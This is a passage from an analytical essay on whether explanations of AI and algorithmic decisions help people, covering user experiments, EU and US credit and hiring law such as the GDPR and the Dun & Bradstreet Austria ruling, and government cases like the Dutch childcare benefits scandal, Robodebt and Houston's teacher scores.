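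In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants who read a model's explanation were better at predicting how the model would answer a changed version of the question. They were also less likely to assume that it would repeat its original answer, especially when that answer was wrong. Being able to predict answers to changed questions is close to Weld's standard for an intelligible model, and the finding agrees with the results of the prediction tests that Mayne and colleagues ran with AI readers. Haag excluded such studies to keep the results comparable. Someone can predict what a model will say without knowing whether it is right, so this ability might be more useful to an auditor than to a clerk.

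### Feeling fairly treated and spotting a wrong decision

Explanations have a more consistent effect on how people feel about a decision. In two experiments for *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public to rate the fairness of legal proceedings under a human or an AI judge. Participants thought the human judge was fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could interpret, and in some circumstances participants thought an AI court was no less fair than a human one. Their preference for human judges seemed to depend more on expecting an accurate and thorough decision than on thinking the judge would understand the parties.

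In Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), participants read about a government decision involving an algorithm, either a refused visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection did, and some of this trust extended to the human official. But the effects differed between the two cases, so an agency could not assume that an explanation would build trust in every case.

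These findings matter for institutions that depend on people's cooperation, and Vredenburgh would probably say that giving people reasons is part of treating them with respect. But the findings don't show that an explanation helps anyone recognize a wrong decision. The participants rated what they read, and they might have given the same ratings to a convincing but false explanation.

Other experiments show that people's impressions of an explanation can be a poor guide to its effects. Palod and colleagues' participants said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the AI's own written reasoning. But a different model had written that argument after the AI had answered. Participants judged 56% of answers correctly when they found the written reasoning helpful and 67% when they didn't. Vasconcelos and colleagues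 describe an earlier study in which people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

To test whether explanations help people contest decisions, researchers would have to include some wrong decisions and see who appeals. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them by mistake, and gives no reasons. If 20% of both the rightly and the wrongly refused appeal, the bank hears from 10 of the 50. A warm and plausible letter might make customers happier but cut appeals to 10% in both groups, so only 5 of the 50 would appeal. A plain list of the late payments with their dates might lead 60% of the wrongly refused to appeal, or 30 people, and leave the rate among the rightly refused at 20%. A survey about fairness could easily rank the warm letter above the list.

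### What a 20-minute task leaves out

Most of these experiments were short, and nobody's loan or benefits depended on them. Bansal and colleagues' reviewers spent 13 minutes on average and earned $3.35. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants $4 for 20 minutes, and predict that people will check more carefully when more is at stake. A judge who may have to defend a decision on appeal has a stronger reason to check than an online worker, but also has too little time per case for the size of the file. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts making serious decisions.

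A short task also can't show how officials would use explanations after a year. They might learn which ones to distrust, or they might stop reading them. What they learn will depend partly on whether they find out when they were wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 studies and found that explanations were associated with better joint performance when participants were told the right answers, and with worse performance when they weren't. Only 10 of the studies gave this feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. If the lack of feedback is responsible, explanations could lead to worse decisions in lending and benefits, where staff seldom learn that a refusal was a mistake.

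Laboratory tasks also contain far more errors than most institutions would tolerate. Half of the answers in the exam experiment were wrong, and on that mix, arguments on both sides gave better results than a one-sided argument. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates when only 5% of the answers were wrong, the order would be reversed:

One-sided argument: 0.95 × 74% + 0.05 × 42% = 72% judged correctly

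Both sides: 0.95 × 68% + 0.05 × 53% = 67% judged correctly

The one-sided argument would do better because it makes people accept more recommendations, although they would also accept more of the wrong ones. People would probably also become less watchful if errors were rare. An agency that wants its staff to catch mistakes should therefore measure how many wrong recommendations they accept, because that number can rise even when overall accuracy improves.

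A requirement to explain could be useful even if readers gain little from the explanations. A developer who has to write down the reasons for a decision might notice that one of them is unlawful, or might choose a simpler model. Experiments on readers cannot detect this effect, because the researchers supply the explanations.

### Developers who had to write explanations

Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, studied people who write explanations. Their 194 participants were graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had already worked or done research in one of those fields. The students had to explain a tool that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic eye disease by writing a handbook about it and a handout about an individual result, which took about eight hours in all. They had attended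 lectures and a lab session on explanation methods but had no training in communicating with patients.

In the first experiment, 124 students received a policy to follow. Some got one sentence asking for clear documentation in plain language, and others also got a detailed list of requirements. The stated purpose was either to preserve people's dignity or to help people work with AI, and some students were given no purpose, which made six versions of the policy. Nahar and colleagues found little difference between the versions. The students mostly wrote what came naturally, such as accuracy figures, and many claimed to have followed requirements they had plainly missed.

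The following semester, 70 students received the detailed policy and lost marks if they didn't follow it. The researchers also told them that the handbook was for nurses or volunteers and the handout for patients. Compliance rose on most requirements, including describing the tool's limitations. But only 20% said what personal data the tool had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm.

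The explanations hardly became easier to understand. Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the handouts in the first experiment and 86% in the second required knowledge of machine learning. Across both experiments, only four handouts met the policy's standard of an eighth-grade reading level. Nearly all the handouts in the first experiment marked areas of the eye photograph, often with no explanation of what the marks meant. One student printed a row of numbers showing how much each pixel along the top edge of the image had contributed.

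A few did much better, including a handout that began "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition", explained that it could cause blindness and told the patient to see a specialist urgently. Enforcement did lead more students to describe how people would use the tool, especially in the handbooks, probably because the policy made them write about limitations and reporting harm.

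The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the one between the six policies, because different students took part in different semesters and the second group also knew who their readers were. The researchers judged the explanations themselves, so nobody knows how nurses or patients would have responded. Companies that make medical devices can use consultants and detailed guidance that the students didn't have. Still, the students had recent training in explanation methods, which many working developers lack. The threat of losing marks led them to include more of the required content, but didn't make that content much clearer.

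Nahar and colleagues recommend that policymakers suggest specific methods, such as interviewing users and running controlled experiments to see whether an explanation works. A regulator could go further and require developers to test the handout before release. Patients might read it and then say what the result means, what they should do next and whom to contact if they think the result is wrong. The handout would pass only if most of them answered correctly, even if it contained every required item.

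## Laws on credit and hiring decisions

Lenders in the EU and the United States must already give refused applicants some explanation of the decision. Employers usually have to tell rejected job applicants much less. The laws differ in what an explanation must contain, and whether someone gets one often depends on how large a part software played in the decision.

### The GDPR before 2025

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then usually ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Under Article 15, they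 can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The word "explanation" appears in the GDPR only in recital 71, which is part of the introductory text and creates no duties by itself. Scholars therefore argued for years about whether the regulation contains a right to explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) notes that France and Hungary settled the question domestically by writing the right into national law.

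Elsewhere, courts often accepted general descriptions. According to Górski, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only how much each factor counts across all cases. That would be enough to work out any individual result from the bank's points formula, but in the bank's neural network, a factor's average weight could be very different from its weight for a particular applicant.

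Credit agencies could also avoid explaining a score by arguing that they had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. A lender that refuses someone because of a low score often can't explain it either, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely removed the agencies' defence in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*. The judgment did not settle how much information the agency then has to give.

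### A phone contract for €10 a month

The most important European judgment on explanations so far is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract and she tried to find out why an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", which didn't help her understand how it had reached the score. The court's decision was final, but the agency disclosed nothing more,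 and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the agency had already done enough.

CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list was demanding. Applied to the loan applicant who scored 60, it would look like this:

| What the expert asked for | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| The personal data used | €2,400 a month and three late payments |
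| The mathematical formula | 30 + 20 × income in thousands − 6 × late payments |
| The value given to each factor | +48 for income, −18 for late payments |
| The ranges within which different data get the same value | None, because the formula has no bands |
| Scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after | A list of other applicants' results |

With all this, an applicant could recalculate the 60 and check whether the bank had treated other people the same way. The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check, because the information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the operator had refused her a €10 contract because of that standing. The court thought the right would be useless if companies could send out incorrect information without anyone being able to tell.

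In February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result, even if the system is complex.

The CJEU also ruled that a company cannot simply hand over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or describe every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. People have a right to contest an automated decision, and the court reasoned that they cannot use that right properly if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. The bank therefore could not meet its duty by sending the applicant its network's parameters. The CJEU's objection to complex formulas does not apply to the one-line points formula, which most applicants could follow with a sentence of help.

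For credit profiles, the CJEU suggested that a national court could instead accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and the bank could give one even for its network. The bank's letter might read: "We used your income and your record of late payments. We would have approved the loan if you had earned €250 more a month or had one fewer late payment."

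Under this suggestion, the bank could mention only the €250, so an applicant whose file included somebody else's late payment would have no reason to look for the mistake. Other parts of the judgment reduce this risk. The applicant must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and has a separate right to see the data and check that they are correct. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which is not binding, adds that people should understand how the system used their data.

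Companies can no longer refuse access simply by citing trade secrets. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. The same applies to other people's data, so the last item on the expert's list would probably go to a judge rather than to CK.

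This seems a sensible place to test whether an explanation is faithful, because an authority can appoint an expert, which an applicant usually cannot do. But somebody has to suspect a problem first, and CK had grounds for suspicion only because the agency's account contradicted the operator's refusal. If the agency had sent a plausible but false account of her finances, it would have broken the same rule, and she would probably never have known. The ruling also came more than five years after the final Austrian decision, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

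### Consumer credit since November 2026

The GDPR's right depends on automation being more or less decisive. For consumer loans, the European Parliament and Council chose a much lower threshold in a directive they adopted in 2023. Under Article 18(8), it is enough that the assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer can then ask the lender for:

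1. a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision;
2. a chance to give their own point of view;
3. a review of both the assessment and the decision.

The bank's applicant would have this right even if a loan officer made the final decision and the only software was a spreadsheet with the points formula. But they would have to ask for the explanation. When the bank refuses a loan, it only has to say so without delay, mention that it used automated processing, and tell the applicant about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

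The bank has a stronger duty if it refuses a loan because of an entry in a credit database. It must tell the applicant, free of charge and without being asked, the result of the search, which database it used and what categories of data it considered. Someone with a common kind of error in their record, such as a stranger's late payment, would at least know where to complain, and member states must make sure that complaint procedures exist.

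The directive also limits what lenders may consider, which makes part of the justification easier to check. Lenders must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records, and they may not rely only on credit history. If the bank's network used an applicant's social media contacts, the bank would breach the directive even if it could fully explain how the network used them.

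Górski considers the low threshold an improvement on the GDPR. Courts will probably draw on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to decide what the explanation must contain, because the wording is so similar. It is too early to say how lenders will respond. Member states had to pass the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023).

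### Article 86 and the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act has its own right to explanation, which legislators added late in the drafting. Article 86 covers decisions that a company or public body makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including systems for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

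Górski argues that Article 86 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to credit scoring, because it applies only where no other EU law provides a right to an explanation, and the Consumer Credit Directive already provides one. Article 86 is therefore likely to be used mainly in areas such as hiring, where a recruiter often looks at a software ranking before deciding. The GDPR seldom covers such decisions, and the credit directive doesn't apply to hiring.

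It is unclear whether a rejected job applicant can use Article 86 today. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the AI Act's duties, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the duties of the companies that build and use them. The Omnibus doesn't amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so the article has applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026.

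An employer could still object that Article 86 applies to high-risk systems, and that legislators postponed Article 6(2), the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk. On this view, no recruitment system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can invoke the right before then. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the systems listed in Annex III, which already exists, and that legislators changed many other dates but not the date for Article 86. The applicant's reading seems slightly better, but a court could reasonably accept either.

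Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to companies using high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts those systems from Article 86 too. The exemption also covers copies of the same model sold after that date. If a vendor first sold a program for ranking CVs in November 2027, an employer who bought the same unchanged program in 2029 might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline.

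### How much human involvement is enough

The table shows how the three European rules would apply to four decisions.

| Decision | GDPR | Credit directive | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's system refuses a loan by itself | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| A loan officer refuses after giving the score little weight | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Software rejects a job applicant by itself | Yes | No | Only for anything the GDPR doesn't already provide |
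| A recruiter rejects someone partly because of a software ranking | Probably not | No | Yes, but perhaps not before December 2027 |

Under the GDPR, whether an applicant with a score of 60 has a right to an explanation can depend on what the loan officer does with the score. This gives the bank a reason to put a person at the end of the process. That person may improve some decisions, but in the experiments on AI-assisted decisions, people accepted many of the wrong recommendations they saw. A bank could therefore add an officer, lose little time and change few decisions, and still argue that it did not owe the applicant an explanation.

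European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under them, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had dismissed drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and treated the dismissals as automated.

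An outsider can rarely see how carefully a loan officer looked at a file. One possible test is how often officers depart from the score. If a bank's officers had reversed only 2 of the last 10,000 refusals, the bank could hardly claim that they were making the decisions. The credit directive avoids this question because its right to an explanation applies whenever the lender used automated processing in any part of the assessment. It is therefore the better model for drafters who want people to receive explanations reliably.

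### Specific reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender either to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. The requirement applies whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision. A lender cannot say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

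The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons a lender gives must be the ones that actually affected its decision, even if an applicant would be puzzled by their connection with creditworthiness. The explanation must therefore be faithful, but the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

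The bank's American notice could therefore list only "income" and "late payments". The applicant would learn which factors mattered, but not that one fewer late payment would have been enough. A European letter that followed the CJEU's suggestion would include that fact.

The commentary also lets lenders choose between methods of selecting the reasons, and the choice can matter. One method compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose they have an average income of €2,500 and two late payments:

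Income: 20 × (2.4 − 2.5) = −2

Late payments: −6 × (3 − 2) = −6

Late payments are clearly the main reason. Another permitted method compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. If that average is €3,000 a month and one late payment, the two factors count equally. With only two factors, both would appear on the notice anyway. But if the bank used 30 factors and listed four, the choice of method could determine whether the notice mentioned the late payments.

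The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. This came close to a true intelligibility requirement, since it would have kept some models out of lending altogether. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against ticking the nearest box on the bureau's sample form. For instance, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what they bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

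The bureau withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from a consumer law centre, notes that the bureau did not question the content or conclusions of any of the 67 documents. The bureau's stated reason was a general policy of not issuing guidance.

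The duty to give specific reasons remains, because it comes from the Act and the regulation. A refused applicant could still argue in court that a lender using an opaque network has breached it, but the regulator no longer has a public statement supporting that argument. A cautious bank might change nothing. Others could now use SHAP to rank the factors in their network's decisions, copy the top four into the form and risk a challenge.

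### Job applicants in the United States

No general American rule requires employers to tell applicants why they were rejected. The main exception is that if a report bought from an outside agency counts against an applicant, the employer must provide a copy before rejecting them, so that they can dispute errors. In an October 2024 circular, the CFPB said this requirement covers many algorithmic scores of workers sold by outside companies. That interpretation might have helped someone like Kyle Behm, whose "red" grade came from a personality test. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025.

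Some states and cities have gone further, and each has had to decide how much automation brings a decision within the rules:

- New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Employers must publish an audit for bias and notify candidates, but they don't have to explain individual rejections.
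- California's privacy regulations will cover automated decisions about jobs from January 2027, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer falls outside them if someone who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.
- Colorado passed a law in 2024 that promised people the principal reasons for an adverse decision if AI was a "substantial factor" in it. Legislators postponed it before it took effect, and its successor, SB 26-189, starts only in January 2027.

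California's test is the most precise about what a human reviewer has to do, but it may be easy to satisfy on paper with a training certificate and a line in the job description.

### What companies have done

The best evidence on employers comes from New York. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software assists "substantially" enough to count, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one ignoring the rule. An agency that looked harder might find more problems, however. In December 2025, state auditors reported at least 17 problems among 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed, where the agency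 had found one.

The evidence on credit consists mostly of individual cases. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its algorithm rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit score and a high, regular income. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring method in general terms and would not say what had counted against him. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 for similar failings. Uber did not comply fully with the Amsterdam judgment, and in 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

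These cases show that authorities will punish a company for giving an empty explanation. They are weak evidence of how often companies do this, because each case began with a person who had unusually good reason to object. Both CK and the Berlin customer had been told, or already knew, that their credit was good. Someone with a mediocre record who got an equally empty letter would be more likely to assume the lender was right.

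State and colleagues designed a case in which a bank's system decides on credit, produced explanations with standard XAI methods, and asked legal experts whether these would satisfy the GDPR. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. The explanations included SHAP values and examples of similar applicants who had received a different result. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would let a person exercise their rights.

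The group was small and hand-picked, and the researchers, rather than a bank's customer service department, wrote the explanations. Still, the examples of similar applicants are close to the counterfactuals the CJEU has in mind. A bank probably can't meet its duty by pasting such a tool's output into a letter, even if it is accurate. Someone has to turn the output into sentences that tell the applicant what to check and dispute.

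The laws may have affected which models banks choose more than what they write to customers. Górski reports, from surveys and his own experience, that banks tend to prefer simple models that are accurate enough. Interpretable models are almost as accurate as complex ones on this kind of data, so this preference is probably good for applicants, who are less likely to be refused a loan because of an error that nobody at the bank can find. But Górski adds that banks use this interpretability mainly to improve their models and support their own developers. A bank that fully understands its formula may therefore still send applicants a letter that explains almost nothing.

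## Government decisions and courts

Public bodies had to give reasons for their decisions long before banks were asked to explain credit scores. In 1970 the US Supreme Court held that officials who cut off someone's welfare payments must state their reasons and the evidence they relied on. France has required reasons for most unfavourable decisions about individuals since 1979. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them, and courts often do too where fairness calls for it.

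Courts use reasons to check whether an official had the legal power to act, applied the right rule and considered the right facts. American courts generally uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds it gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't defend the decision with reasons they think of later. This is a problem for post-hoc explanations of AI outputs. If a benefits office refuses a claim because of a score and works out its reasons only when the claimant sues, a court has good cause to doubt them.

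Under the Supreme Court of Canada's judgment in *Vavilov* (2019), a court reviewing an official's decision usually starts with the reasons and asks whether the decision is justified, transparent and intelligible. This comes close to requiring that AI outputs be intelligible, but the court assesses the official's reasoning, so a decision with well-argued reasons could be upheld even if nobody understood the software that suggested it.

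### The French limit on systems that revise their own rules

France probably has the strictest rule on government algorithms. According to the Défenseur des droits (2025), the French rights ombudsman, a 2016 law gives agencies special duties whenever they use an algorithm to make or help make a decision about an individual, even if it involves no personal data. If the person asks, the agency must say how far the algorithm contributed, what data it used, how it weighted that data in the person's case and what operations it performed.

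In 2018 the French parliament allowed agencies to make some decisions by algorithm alone. The bill already required them to keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it. *Amendement No CL237* (Forteza, 2018), by the bill's rapporteur, added that the purpose of this control was to be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the agency had applied the algorithm to them.

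Opponents challenged the bill before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws are constitutional. They argued that if an algorithm could revise its own rules, the administration would not know which rules it was applying. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the council upheld the provision because agencies could rely solely on an algorithm only under these conditions:

1. The decision must state that it was based on an algorithm, and the agency must describe the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, it can't rely solely on the algorithm.
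2. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever decides the appeal can't rely solely on the algorithm either.
3. The algorithm must not use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions or health.
4. The agency must control the algorithm well enough to give the explanation that Forteza's amendment describes.

The council concluded from the fourth condition that an agency can't rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

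This doesn't ban machine learning. An agency could train a neural network, stop it from learning further and approve every later update. The network would then no longer revise its own rules, but the agency would still have to explain in detail how it had treated each person, which might be impossible. By contrast, a simple points formula that changed its own weights every night would be easy to understand on any given day, but an agency could not rely on it alone without approving the changes.

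The main gap is that these conditions apply only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision. If an official also considers the file, the agency must still inform people, but the ban does not apply. French law has also made exceptions. Universities, for example, did not have to disclose the algorithms they used to rank applicants, as long as applicants could ask for the criteria and the academic reasons for the decision. A students' union challenged this exception before the Constitutional Council. In April 2020 the council upheld it but required each university to publish its criteria after the admissions round and say how far it had used an algorithm.

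### Canada and Australia

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers more decisions than the French ban because it applies to systems that make a decision "in whole or in part". Federal departments must tell people in advance that they use such a system, and afterwards give them a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made. They must also assess each system's likely impact and publish the results. A person must make the final decision when a system is at either of the two highest of four impact levels.

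The directive has large gaps. It applies only to systems that departments developed, bought or significantly modified after 1 April 2020, and it excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It is also a government policy, not a statute. Parliament has not passed a general AI law, and a privacy bill introduced in June 2026 deliberately leaves AI out, although it includes some duties on automated decisions (Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026)).

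Canada's experience also shows that such a duty is hard to write. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the meaning of "meaningful explanation" was unclear. A 2023 revision therefore listed what departments should include, such as the system's role, the criteria it applied and the main factors behind the decision. The list covers both explanation and justification, which is an improvement on most laws.

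Australia's new duty is much weaker. From 10 December 2026, government agencies and many companies must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

| Country | When the rule applies | What the person receives | Limit on using the system |
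|---|---|---|---|
| France | An algorithm makes or helps make a decision about an individual | Notice and, on request, the data, weights and operations in their case | No sole reliance on a system that revises its own rules without control |
| Canada | A federal system makes all or part of a decision | Notice and an explanation of how and why | A person makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels |
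| Australia | A program makes a significant decision or contributes to it substantially and directly | A general description in a privacy policy | None |

An Australian who loses a benefit could therefore read that the agency uses income data in automated decisions and still not know what happened in their own case.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. From 2013, the tax authority, which pays the benefit, used a model trained on past cases to choose which applications officials should check. Prajescu and Confalonieri report in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) that the model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality.

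According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the officials who checked these applications received no information about why the model had rated the applications as high-risk. The families knew even less. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) reports that when some families tried to challenge the system, they learned that officials had no access to the algorithm's inputs.

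The checks had severe consequences because of how officials applied the benefit rules. If a parent had made even a small mistake, the authority often reclaimed the whole benefit. For example, a parent who received €12,000 in a year but failed to pay €300 of their own share of the childcare bill could have to repay all €12,000. The authority also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, which prevented them from getting a normal repayment plan.

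Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected between 2005 and 2019, and the government later recognized around 40,000 as victims. Busuioc and colleagues list bankruptcies, lasting damage to mental health and thousands of children taken into foster care, though it is unclear how many of those placements the benefits cases caused. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticized the authority's treatment of 232 families. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

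Requiring an explanation of why the model had flagged each family would probably have helped. An official who saw "not a Dutch national" at the top of a list of reasons might have objected, and a lawyer would have. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

But much of the injustice had nothing to do with opaque software. The 232 families in the ombudsman's report came under suspicion because investigators had targeted their childcare agency, not because a model had flagged them. The practice of reclaiming everything was also easy to understand, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Even if the letters had fully explained why the model had flagged each family, the authority could still have demanded the €12,000.

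### Robodebt

The Australian system that spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights became known as Robodebt. It began as a pilot in 2015 and went online nationally in 2016. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 possible overpayments a year, and the automated system soon sent about that many notices a week.

A simplified example shows how it created debts. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed a benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above 100 dollars. The system assumed that the person earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight of the year.

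Supposed benefit reduction: 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 450 dollars a fortnight

Supposed debt: 13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars

The person owed nothing but might have had to find payslips from several years earlier to prove it, because the government had in effect moved the burden of proof onto them.

According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million of it from 381,000 of them. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before conceding a test case, and agreed in 2020 to refund the money. In 2023 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

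The officials who ran the scheme could easily understand its rule. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the pilot, that using averages in this way was inconsistent with the law. From early 2017, members of an appeals tribunal also found that an average alone didn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed these decisions nor changed the scheme, and because the decisions were unpublished, most other recipients didn't hear of them.

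Requiring the outputs to be intelligible to officials would therefore have changed nothing, but requiring an intelligible explanation for recipients might have exposed the error sooner. The early letters asked people to confirm or correct their yearly income but didn't explain what the system would do with it. Many more people would probably have objected to a letter that said: "We have assumed that you earned $1,000 each fortnight, including those when you reported no income."

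Even so, exposing the averaging error would not have been enough, because journalists and welfare groups had explained it publicly by early 2017 and the scheme ran for almost three more years. Requiring officials to justify each debt would have been more useful, because no law allowed them to treat an average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. But the government had already ignored its own lawyers, so somebody outside the department would have needed the power to check the justifications and stop the letters.

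The royal commission recommended that agencies give people a clear way to seek review, describe automated processes in plain language, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The duty that starts on 10 December requires much less. A privacy policy could meet it by saying that the agency uses computers and income data to calculate debts, without mentioning that it averages income.

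### Houston's teacher scores

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly with a private company's software, which estimated how much each teacher had contributed to their pupils' test results. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The legal problem was that the company treated its code as a trade secret, and teachers could not get enough information to recalculate their scores.

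The teachers' union and several teachers sued, and in May 2017 a federal court let one of their constitutional claims go to trial. Under American law, a public employer must follow a fair procedure to take away a job in which someone has a protected interest. The court thought a jury could find the procedure unfair because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The district didn't check the scores either. It was also reluctant to correct errors, because changing one teacher's data would have meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district and might have changed everyone else's score.

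The court rejected the claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use, because a government needs only a rational basis for such a policy. The teachers therefore had a stronger claim to check their scores than to have accurate ones. The court added that the company could keep its secrets, but that the district might then have to stop using the company's software for such decisions. The French Constitutional Council took much the same position a year later.

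The case settled in October 2017, before trial, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers had no way to verify them. The ruling therefore carries less authority than a final judgment would have, but it offers a practical test, which is whether the teachers had enough information for an expert to reproduce the result. This doesn't require every teacher to understand the statistics.

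### Whether machine learning can satisfy the duty

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the data scientist David Lehr argued in 2017 and 2019 that American agencies can use machine learning without breaking their duty to give reasons. They distinguish between "fishbowl transparency", which means letting the public see what government is doing, and "reasoned transparency", which means giving reasons for it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

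1. The law requires agencies to give adequate reasons, not to describe every step that led to a decision.
2. An agency can explain what it designed an algorithm to achieve, what data it used and how it tested the results.
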